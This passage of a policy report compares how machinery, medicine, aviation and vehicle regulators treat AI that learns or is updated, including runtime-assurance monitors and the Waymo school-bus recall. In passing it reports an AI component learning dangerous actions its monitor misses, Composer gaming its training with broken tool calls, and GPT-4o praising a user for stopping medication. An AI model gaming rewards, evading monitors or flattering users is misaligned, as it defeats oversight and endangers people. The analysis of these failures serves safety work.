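The correction requirement calls for a strong form of user intervention, but the regulation doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction or how. Every machine already needs a stop control, and most need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Stopping the machine doesn't correct a learned fault, because the machine will behave the same way when it restarts. The regulation describes emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

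A manufacturer could meet the requirement by storing the software version that the notified body assessed and letting a supervisor restore it on site. This would work even if nobody understood what the machine had learned. A design that let only the manufacturer's engineers make corrections, and only remotely, would be harder to justify, since the factory might lose its internet connection or the manufacturer might be closed at night.

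Corrections could also train unsafe behavior into the machine, as in the CodeBot example. The ban on hazardous changes also covers changes made by people, so a worker should not be able to "correct" a cautious robot until it no longer responds to a real danger.

### A robot that learns from false alarms

Suppose that a packing robot stops when its camera system detects someone within 1.5 metres. The system needs 0.2 seconds to react, the arm needs another 0.5 seconds to stop, and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. In that time, the person covers

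1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 metres

so the robot stops before the person reaches it. But it also stops for trolleys and hanging coats, and workers press a button to mark these false alarms. The system learns on site to watch for longer before it decides. If its reaction time rises to 0.5 seconds, the person covers 1.6 metres and reaches the arm while it is still moving.

The manufacturer can prevent this with a fixed limit on the reaction time. The arm stops in time if the reaction time is below 1.5 / 1.6 − 0.5, or about 0.44 seconds. The system can then keep learning as long as its reaction time stays below that limit, and the notified body can check before the sale that learning cannot push it higher.

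Recognition errors are much harder to limit. Suppose people enter the zone 200 times a day and the original system misses one entry in 100,000, or one every 500 days on average. After months of learning from false alarms, it misses one in 10,000, or one every 50 days. The workers quickly notice that the robot stops less often for trolleys, but they may work beside the more dangerous system for weeks before it misses anyone.

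The factory also couldn't confirm the original error rate from its own experience. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than one entry in 100,000, the factory would need about 300,000 entries without a miss, which would take around four years. The manufacturer would need test recordings from many sites, or a second sensor that doesn't learn and can stop the robot independently.

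The regulation prohibits the dangerous result and leaves the manufacturer to show that its design prevents that result. It does not explicitly require a new test or a person's approval after each learned change. The outside assessment takes place before the robot has learned anything on site, so it can examine the limits and the learning method but not the later versions. A gradual rise in missed detections may not count as a substantial modification, because machinery law counts a change as substantial only if it also makes certain new protective measures necessary.

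Decision data only has to be kept for one year, so if someone is injured after 18 months of use, records from the first six months may be gone. Investigators might be unable to see when the system began to change. A manufacturer could avoid this by keeping a small sample of decisions and a copy of the model from each month.

### What changed in July 2026

The amending regulation of July 2026 left these rules in place. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for other regulated products.

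The new requirements must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They include the duty to control feedback loops, which is relevant to a robot that learns from false alarms. They do not include the deployer's duties in Article 26 and will mainly concern the manufacturer, although general workplace safety law will still apply to the factory.

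The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The robot's person detector would qualify, but software meant only to make the robot pack faster would not.

### Medicine factories: a frozen model for critical tasks

*Good manufacturing practice*, or GMP, is the set of quality rules that inspectors apply to medicine factories. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicine inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI, *Annex 22*, for consultation. It covers models used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example is a camera system that accepts or rejects vials.

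The draft covers only static models, in which all parameters "have been finally set". It says that models which continuously and automatically learn during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications". It says the same about models that can give different outputs for identical inputs, generative AI and large language models. Companies may use these for less critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

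In the terms used for Composer and ChatGPT, the draft excludes online learning but allows occasional retraining. A factory can, for example, collect images of rejected vials for six months and retrain the model separately. The new version can then enter use only as a controlled change, as the software company Scilife explains.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 17 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), and European Pharmaceutical Review expected a final version in 2026.

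### Test data, change control and human review

Under the PIC/S draft, the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. An expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria, and the company approves them before testing starts. The test data must include rare variations and enough examples of each relevant subgroup to give reliable results.

This can require many defective products. Suppose that human inspectors catch 95% of cracked vials. To show with 95% confidence that a model catches at least that share, the company would need to test it on 59 cracked vials with no misses, or 93 with one miss. If the company treated ten kinds of defect as separate subgroups, it would need at least 590 defective vials.

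The company must also keep the test data away from the people who train the model, and record when and how many times it uses the data. Someone who has seen the test data should not train the same model. If the company is too small to separate the roles, that person may train the model only with a colleague who hasn't seen the data. An inspector could use the count to judge how much reuse might have weakened the tests, which is also a concern with CursorBench.

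The draft advises against using generated test data unless the company can fully justify it. This conflicts with the continual validation method of Sun and colleagues, which relies on new simulated cases for each update. The caution makes sense for photographs of vials, because an image generator might leave out flaws that a real production line creates, but less sense for a task with well-understood statistics, such as the drug comparison in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

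Before a model goes into use, the company must put it under *change control*, a procedure for recording and assessing changes. Change control also covers the equipment and materials around the model, so a new lamp or a different type of glass can trigger an assessment even if the model's parameters stay the same. The company must fully justify any decision not to retest. It must also monitor the model's performance, watch for drift in the input data and have measures to detect unauthorised changes.

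If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's training and performance, as it would for any manual task, and keep records. Depending on the risk, someone may have to check every output. These requirements treat the human reviewer as a safeguard that can fail. OpenAI and Cursor have not publicly done the same for the people who review their updates.

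The draft comes close to requiring manual release, since it calls for approval of the test plan and results, but it doesn't require one named person to authorise the release of a new version. Approving the results must include reviewing the features that influenced the model's decisions. This review could reveal, for example, that the model was reacting to reflections instead of cracks.

### Objections and the regulators' response

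The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which is helping to draft the annex, is reconsidering the exclusion. Its notice about an expert workshop, *Good manufacturing practice*, reports that consultation responses suggested support for potentially allowing technologies such as generative AI. That support does not necessarily extend to models that keep learning in use, because regulators could allow only frozen language models, which can still give different answers to the same question.

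EMA also asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how companies should validate them, and how safeguards could stay effective as the models changed. Another question was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough. If so, the exclusion could remain for those decisions and end for others.

The workshop took place on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned the first day's main presentations to speakers from EFPIA, which represents drug companies, and the professional associations PDA and ISPE. The longest was on validation. The drafting group planned to review the contributions in private the next day. Scilife notes that the workshop did not amend the draft, so the exclusion remains the regulators' provisional position.

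In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) draw on robot research to make a broader argument against approving only a fixed version. Like Barez, they warn that such an approval becomes outdated once the model changes. They also describe what robots can gain from learning. An Nvidia system that writes and keeps its own skills raised its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks from 4% to 31%.

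One proposal would fix what a robot is allowed to do and let its skills change within those limits. A robot could learn to grip lower because a glass shelf bends, but it could not adopt a rule that lets it override its grip limits when it is uncertain. The operator would have to digitally sign any extension of the robot's authority. This resembles the Machinery Regulation's fixed task and movement space, but adds a form of manual approval for the most important changes.

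The proposal alone would not solve the packing robot problem, because a robot that fails to detect someone does not request more authority and moves within its normal space. A rule against moving near people would help only if the monitor had its own reliable way of detecting them. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on correctly identifying the effects of each action, which remains an open problem for robots with a wide range of possible actions. They also disclose that they built the system they use as their main example.

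### Limits or exclusion?

A medicine factory could come under both sets of rules. Its packing robot could have a person detector that learns on site, but the camera system that inspects vials would not be allowed to.

| | Machinery Regulation | Draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | Allowed within limits set before sale | Advised against for critical tasks |
| Validation of updates | Outside assessment before sale, but no explicit test of each learned change | A retest, or a full justification for not doing one |
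| Redundant checking | Moving parts must stop if a protective device fails, but there is no general duty to add a second detector | Human review where the company has tested the model less |
| User intervention | Correction possible at all times, plus stop controls | A person makes the final decision in some uses |
| Manual release | Not required | Approval of test plans and results, but no named person for the release |

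Treating the two systems differently is reasonable. A robot can usually be made safe by stopping it, and factories differ enough that learning on site could be useful. A vial inspection system works in conditions that the company keeps steady, so it has less to gain from continual learning. Its errors are also harder to notice. If staff re-examine only the vials it rejects, they can correct its false alarms but not its missed cracks, and a system that learned from those corrections would tend to reject too few vials. Patients might receive the defective vials before anyone discovered the problem.

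Excluding models that keep learning also provides clearer evidence, because every vial in a batch can go through the same tested model. But if a new glass supplier makes the frozen model less accurate, the factory must slow down, inspect by hand or wait for a retrained version to pass its tests. A learning system might adapt within hours, but the factory would then rely on an untested version.

Limits work well when engineers can express the danger as a number the machine cannot exceed, such as a speed, a distance or a reaction time. They work less well when safety depends on recognising something correctly, because the limit then has to be an error rate, which someone must keep measuring. For a person detector, a sensible compromise would be to let the system learn to stop more readily on its own, but require a separate test before it may stop less often. The robot would still have too many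 false alarms between updates, but it would not become more dangerous by learning to avoid them.

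## Aircraft: models frozen before flight and independent monitors

Stopping usually makes a packing robot safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so aviation regulators are cautious about systems that learn in use. The European regulator proposes to rule out such learning for safety-related AI, much as the draft rules for medicine factories do for critical tasks. The American regulator treats it as a subject for research. Aviation has also developed a form of redundant checking in which a simple program monitors a complicated one and takes over before the complicated one can cause an accident.

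### A fixed design, with evidence to match the danger

A regulator approves the design of an aircraft type, and every aircraft of that type must match the approved design. Engineers turn the requirements for the whole aircraft into requirements for each system, and then for each piece of hardware or software. At every step they show that the lower requirement follows from the one above it.

The evidence required depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. A safety assessment puts each possible failure into one of five classes, and the class determines the *design assurance level*, which sets how rigorously the company must develop and check the part. The probabilities below are the usual limits for large passenger aircraft.

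| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, heavy workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No comparable limit | D |
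| No safety effect | None | None | E |

Testing alone could never establish the strictest of these figures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, a company would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. For a major failure, it would need 300,000 hours, which 1,000 simulators running in real time could complete in 12.5 days. Any change to the software would restart the count. Regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked critical software.

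A neural network breaks this chain of evidence because nobody designed its parameters. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a network may contain thousands of weights that engineers cannot trace to any requirement. Engineers also normally list the ways a part can fail and work out the effects, but they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. The FAA suggests extensive stress tests of the AI component, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

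### The FAA: "learned" and "learning" AI

The FAA first released its roadmap in August 2024 (FAA, 2024). It separates *learned* AI, which is static in use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in use. These correspond to frozen models and online learning.

A company can assess a learned system as part of the aircraft's design. It may then collect data from flights, retrain the system and release an update, but it must show that each new version is safe. The FAA sees advantages in frequent updates, since flight data can quickly reveal faults and show how urgently they need fixing. It also accepts that checking each version limits how often a company can update, and it wants methods of checking that are proportionate to the risk. A company that released a version every five hours, as Cursor did, would need either a very quick way to check each one or a product that posed very little risk.

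The FAA writes that for a learning system "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the evidence has to cover the learning process. The system might learn inaccurate information, or lessons that do not hold elsewhere, and could become less safe. The roadmap suggests that new regulations may be necessary, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification, but the FAA does not say how either would work. The suggestion is close to the continuous certification Barez proposed.

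Pilots need to know how an automatic system normally behaves and how it malfunctions, and some of that knowledge goes out of date if the system changes between flights. The FAA rejects descriptions of AI as a copilot partly because a pilot might then expect a malfunctioning computer to behave like a confused colleague. It also wants to make clear that the people who design and maintain the system are responsible for it, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere.

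The roadmap does not bind companies. The FAA works through individual projects, with documents tailored to each, and wants to gain experience with less critical functions first. A speaker at an industry panel covered in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* contrasted this with trying to regulate every possibility in advance. The approach lets companies start before general rules exist, but it gives newcomers little idea of what evidence will be enough. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on 28 September 2026.

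### EASA: learning stays on the ground

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also began by handling individual projects, but it has gone further towards written rules. When companies proposed to build neural networks into their systems, it issued a *special condition*, an extra requirement for designs that the existing rules do not cover. The condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), supplemented the rules for smaller aeroplanes. To gain approval, an applicant had to meet every relevant objective in EASA's guidance on machine learning, which was otherwise only advisory.

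EASA's longer-term plan is its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). EASA (2026) summarises the roadmap's main levels of AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Level 0 covers automatic processing of information that has no direct link to a decision.

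In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements apply to much of aviation through aviation's own rules, and will now apply to machinery in the same way. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models trained on labelled or unlabelled data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning and generative AI later.

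EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments "at this stage". Developers must train the model offline and introduce updates through a controlled and documented process. Operators must monitor the system in use, with measurable indicators, and keep records that investigators can follow. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system's task may be.

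As in medicine factories, manufacturers can still retrain a model occasionally. They could, for example, retrain a landing aid on a year of recorded landings. Pilots may object to the recording. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that companies should get pilots' collective consent before using their data, pay them for its continuing value, and not pool it for commercial purposes. The association has an interest in the payment, but Cursor's Privacy Mode raises the same question of consent for programmers. If too many pilots refused, the manufacturer would have less data for finding faults as well as for training.

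The rules remain unfinished. Comments on the proposal closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to connect the general specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation, but it was not on that list in July. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements. In June, EASA (2026) also published a new draft of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August.

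Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that a person can override, before 2035. AI has advanced quickly enough since the 2023 roadmap that companies may apply for approval much sooner, but gathering the evidence could be slower.

### A joint standard that is still a draft

Manufacturers need an agreed method for producing that evidence, and two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked on one together since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes a first edition that covers only *supervised* learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, and only models that do not adapt in use. This edition goes no higher than assurance level C, so it cannot support a model whose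 own failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

The draft treats a model in use as ordinary software that either qualifies or does not, so it makes no provision for a model that has learned since it qualified. The first edition does not cover reinforcement learning either, so a company could not use the standard for a model trained like Composer, even if it did all the training before release. EASA's proposal also covers learning from unlabelled data, but manufacturers would have to find another accepted method for it.

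The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. SAE and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

A learning system might need less evidence of its own safety if something else could always prevent it from doing harm. Engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*. It has three main parts: a complicated component that nobody has fully verified, a simple monitor, and a simple backup controller. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly before flight and then leave them unchanged.

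1. The untrusted component proposes an action, such as a steeper descent.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and position, preferably from its own sensors. It calculates where the aircraft could be by the time the backup takes effect.
3. If the backup could still recover from there, the system carries out the proposed action.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the action and switches control to the backup.
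5. The backup flies a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. Control returns to the first component only under conditions that the designers have set in advance.

The difficult part is choosing when to switch, because the monitor must act while recovery is still possible. Suppose that a drone is descending at 50 metres per second, the backup needs 0.6 seconds to take effect, and its pull-up reduces the descent by 20 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the untrusted component spends those 0.6 seconds steepening the descent by 10 metres per second every second. The drone then loses

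50 × 0.6 + ½ × 10 × 0.6² = 31.8 metres

before the backup takes effect, by which time it is descending at 56 metres per second. The pull-up takes another

56² / (2 × 20) = 78.4 metres

so the monitor must intervene at least 110 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the sensors. This calculation assumes the worst command the component could give. The limit therefore stays valid however often the component is retrained, or even if it learns in flight, provided that the drone itself does not change.

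The US Air Force has used a similar design on its F-16 fighters since 2014, except that the untrusted component is the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. It can do this even if the pilot has lost consciousness.

Runtime assurance could also help with certification. ARP4754A, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows some parts of a critical function to have a lower assurance level if the parts are sufficiently independent. A function whose failure would be catastrophic can combine one part at level A with another at level C, the highest level in the draft standard for machine learning. In principle, a level A monitor and backup could therefore let a learned component contribute to a function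 that it could not be certified to perform alone. EASA uses similar reasoning for AI tools in aviation companies. A tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified, but it needs qualification if people rely on unverified outputs in safety-related work.

### What shared faults do to the numbers

Both concessions depend on the word "independent". Suppose that a component gives an unsafe output once in 1,000 uses, and that its monitor misses one unsafe output in 100. If the two fail independently, an unsafe output gets through with probability

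1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

or once in 100,000 uses. Now suppose that in 10% of the component's failures, the monitor has the same fault and always misses the problem. It still catches 99% of the rest. The probability becomes

0.001 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about 11 in 100,000. The system is eleven times as dangerous, although the monitor works as well as before in nine failures out of ten.

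A better monitor of the same kind would barely help. If it missed only one in 1,000 of the remaining failures, the figure would fall from 10.9 to 10.1 in 100,000. Halving the proportion of shared faults, from 10% to 5%, would cut it to about 6. Even if only 1% of faults were shared, the risk would be double the original. Spending on a different sensor or method is therefore likely to achieve more than refining a monitor that fails in the same situations as the component.

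Updates make this worse, and ordinary tests can miss the problem. In 100,000 uses, the component above fails 100 times, and the monitor shares the fault in ten of those cases. Suppose that retraining removes 50 failures, all of a kind that the monitor usually catches. The component's failure rate halves, but the number of unsafe outputs that get through falls only from 10.9 to 10.4. The monitor's miss rate applies to only one version of the component, so the operator has to measure it again after each update. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 2% of failures, the operator would need 149 failures without a miss, or roughly 149,000 uses of the original component. Engineers can save time by creating failures deliberately, if those resemble the real ones.

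### Why monitors share faults

A monitor trained on the same data as the component is likely to have the same gaps. If that data includes no runway edges buried in snow, both may mistake the edge of a ploughed strip for the runway edge. Wrong labels in the data can lead both to make the same mistake, and if they share a camera, both receive the same blurred image. Using a different network design for the monitor doesn't remove any of these causes of shared error.

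Separate development teams do not guarantee independence either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They ran every program on one million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, many more than would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on some inputs eight failed.

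The experiment tested complete programs written by students, not neural networks or simple monitors, so its figures do not apply to aircraft. But it shows that people can make the same mistakes without copying each other, probably because some inputs are hard for everyone. A monitor that solves an easier problem from different information is more likely to be independent. For instance, one that compares height with a terrain map does not need to interpret a camera image, though it will still fail if the map omits a new crane.

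Training can also create shared blind spots. If a component is penalized whenever the monitor intervenes, it may learn dangerous actions that the monitor does not detect, much as Composer learned to issue broken tool calls. Operators should therefore be wary of using interventions as an automatic reward signal.

False alarms may lead crews to distrust the monitor and tempt the manufacturer to loosen its limits. If the monitor blocks one safe action in 200, it will intervene unnecessarily about 500 times in 100,000 uses, compared with 100 real failures. EASA warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough without suitable training, alerts and means of recovery.

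### Hazards that a simple monitor cannot recognise

A simple monitor works only if it can measure the danger and switch to a backup that is safer than carrying on. Flying too low meets both conditions, but recognition errors often do not. Autonomy Global quotes a panellist who described a system that stopped for an unexpected object on a taxiway without pilot action. A monitor could check that the aircraft was slow enough to stop in time, but, as with the packing robot, it would need its own radar or other sensor to detect an object the camera system had missed.

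Bad advice is also hard to catch. An assistant might recommend an emergency landing at an airport that has a long enough runway and is close enough to reach with the remaining fuel, but has a storm approaching. A monitor could check the runway and the fuel, but weighing the storm against a passenger's medical condition takes the judgement that the assistant was supposed to provide. The European Cockpit Association would leave all such decisions to the crew, who can catch some of these errors if they have the time and information to question the recommendation.

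Other hazards develop across many flights. For example, a landing system might learn to touch down slightly further along the runway each month because this makes landings smoother. Every landing would stay within the limit, so the monitor would never intervene, but the distance left for braking would keep shrinking. As with bio-creep, the trend would show up only in a comparison with the approved version. EASA's proposed monitoring in service could provide that comparison.

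Runtime assurance is harder still to apply to a chatbot. A filter can block instructions for making a weapon, but the GPT-4o reply that praised someone for stopping their medication contained no forbidden words and crossed no measurable limit. There is also no obvious backup. Refusing to answer is safe when someone asks for malware, but it could be harmful when someone in distress asks for help.

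## Cars: approval of software updates to vehicles in use

A carmaker can send new driving software to thousands of vehicles overnight, so car regulators deal with updates far more often than aviation regulators do. In the EU and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the manufacturer must check whether later updates affect that approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator usually steps in after a fault appears on the road. In 2025, for example, it stepped in after an update made some of Waymo's driverless taxis drive past stopped school buses.

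### How driving software learns from a fleet

Driving software usually learns from a whole fleet. Cars record selected moments, such as sudden braking or a near miss, and send them to the company. Engineers add the recordings to the training data, retrain the model on central computers and test the new version in simulated traffic. They may also test it in shadow mode, where it runs in cars on the road and receives the same sensor data as the live version but cannot steer or brake. The company compares the two versions' decisions. If the new version does well, the company releases it to a few cars before the rest of the fleet.

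*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a cycle of safety work that continues after release. Engineers analyse the causes of each incident, correct the software, repeat earlier tests, update the safety case and send out the new version.

Every car drives with a frozen model between updates. A car that learned on its own would adjust its parameters from its own trips, and after a year two cars of the same type might react differently to the same cyclist. An authority could then no longer approve the type by examining one car. Existing rules are designed for cars that don't change in this way. Qin and colleagues write that vehicle regulators already require signed software updates "for cars that do not learn".

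Silent testing puts nobody at risk, but it covers only the situations the cars happen to meet. Suppose a new version would wrongly drive past one in every 200 stopped school buses. If the fleet meets 600 such buses during the test, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is about 95%. During the summer holidays, the fleet might meet only ten, and the chance would be about 5%. Silent testing also cannot show how other drivers would respond to the new version, because they see only what the live version does. Engineers need simulation or a test track for that.

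### UN Regulation 156: tying software to an approval

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has governed vehicle software updates since 22 January 2021. UNECE hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. The regulation covers updates made in a workshop as well as those sent over the air, according to *UNECE R156* by the software company itemis.

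The manufacturer first needs a *software update management system*, a set of documented procedures for testing, recording and protecting updates and for finding the vehicles that should receive them. An approval authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), by Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest industry standard.

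An identifier called the RXSWIN links the software in a car to its approvals. For steering, which UN Regulation 79 covers, it would begin with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's own number for the software, according to *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* by the testing company UL Solutions. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard port in the car. UL Solutions says each software version should have its own identifier, but R156 requires a new one only if an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two retrained models could therefore share an identifier, and an investigator would have to ask the manufacturer which one the car was using. The manufacturer must always be able to show which software versions an identifier covers.

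Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything that an authority has approved, and record the result. A new map display normally would not, but a retrained model for automatic emergency braking might, because a separate UN regulation sets tests for emergency braking. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. The manufacturer must also check whether the update adds functions that the vehicle did not have at approval. As with substantial modifications under the EU's AI Act, the company makes the initial judgement about its own change, but for vehicles an outside body has audited its process for making that judgement.

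Before an update, the manufacturer must tell owners what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during it. Afterwards, the manufacturer must tell them whether it succeeded. This is more information than ChatGPT's users got in April 2025, but the regulation does not give owners the right to refuse an update or return to an earlier version.

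If an update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous software or enter a safe state, and it must have enough power for that recovery before the update begins. These requirements protect against faulty installation, but not against an update that installs correctly and then makes the car drive badly, which is the more likely problem with a retrained model.

### The UN rules on automated driving

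Regulation 156 covers how software reaches cars, and other rules cover how well the cars drive. For self-driving cars, those rules will be in UN Regulation 185. Governments approved its text in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

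The same meeting established a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The two texts differ mainly in legal effect. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries applying the UN regulation are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals. The global text is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides whether to use it.

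Both texts cover systems that do all the driving in certain conditions, even if a person must take over elsewhere. The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The texts set few numerical limits to support this standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

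Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must manage safety throughout the product's life and undergo periodic internal and external audits. Its safety case must define where the system may drive, including road types, speeds and weather, and support its claims with simulations, track tests and road tests. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or more tests. The car must also store safety-related data in a form that investigators can retrieve.

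According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the manufacturer must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences after release, report significant events soon after they happen and describe wider trends periodically. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) suggests also using this monitoring as an early warning that an updated system no longer responds like the version that passed the original assessment, which would help to detect bio-creep.

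Consumer Reports supports a maintained safety case because it stops assurances from going out of date as the software changes. But it argues that a comparison with a hypothetical human driver needs objective criteria. Without them, a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about whether a retrained system still qualifies, with nothing to settle the matter.

The rules on later changes are the least finished part. UN vehicle regulations normally require a manufacturer to report a modification of an approved type, and the authority then decides whether it needs more evidence. For automated driving, governments have listed "system updates and thresholds" for a second phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which summarises UN documents. That phase opens with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its proposals are due by January 2029, and many updates will reach cars before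 then.

In October, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run a management system for AI covering training data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. They would then not need a new approval for each model update. This would extend the approach of Regulation 156 from delivering software to training it. A general management system need not list the permitted changes and their tests, as a predetermined change control plan for a medical device does, so the authority would have fewer specific commitments to enforce.

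The question is harder for *end-to-end* systems, which use a single AI model for the whole task, from interpreting sensor data to deciding how to drive. Japan has pointed out that their decisions are difficult to trace and their errors difficult to reproduce. Retraining an end-to-end model may also alter any aspect of its driving, while engineers updating a modular system can concentrate their tests on the part they changed and its connections to the rest. According to Japan's summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), most governments and companies that commented thought Regulation 185 could apply to end-to-end systems. The summary lists retraining among the topics under discussion.

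### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but no federal standard yet deals specifically with automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, and it recently streamlined this requirement to reduce the burden on them, according to NHTSA (2026).

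In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the UN text. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, though the text may influence American regulators. In July 2026 NHTSA began work on new voluntary guidance instead, and it is accepting comments until July 2027.

If a car is recalled for a software defect, the company can send out a corrected version, so the owner no longer has to take the car to a garage. The legal process consists largely of documents.

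### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces a fault in the company's cars to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. An older feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

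| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the August software |
| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
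| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The last car received the fix 56 days after the first known incident. OpenAI took at most five days to withdraw its faulty version of GPT-4o, but it went back to an earlier version, while Waymo wrote and tested a new one. Waymo's report does not mention whether the company considered returning to the software it had used before August, which had not shown this behaviour. Going back might have been quicker, but Waymo would have lost any improvements in the newer release.

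Every car had been repaired more than two weeks before Waymo decided on the formal recall, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. It created a public record of the cause and the dates. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI had to produce such a record for their faulty updates.

Waymo reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The citation and passing counts measure different things, and either may omit some incidents.

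Crash reports could not have alerted NHTSA, because no car had hit anything. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) explains that a media report about a car in Atlanta prompted the investigation. A duty to report serious traffic violations as well as crashes could have let the agency act earlier.

### Whether the remedy held

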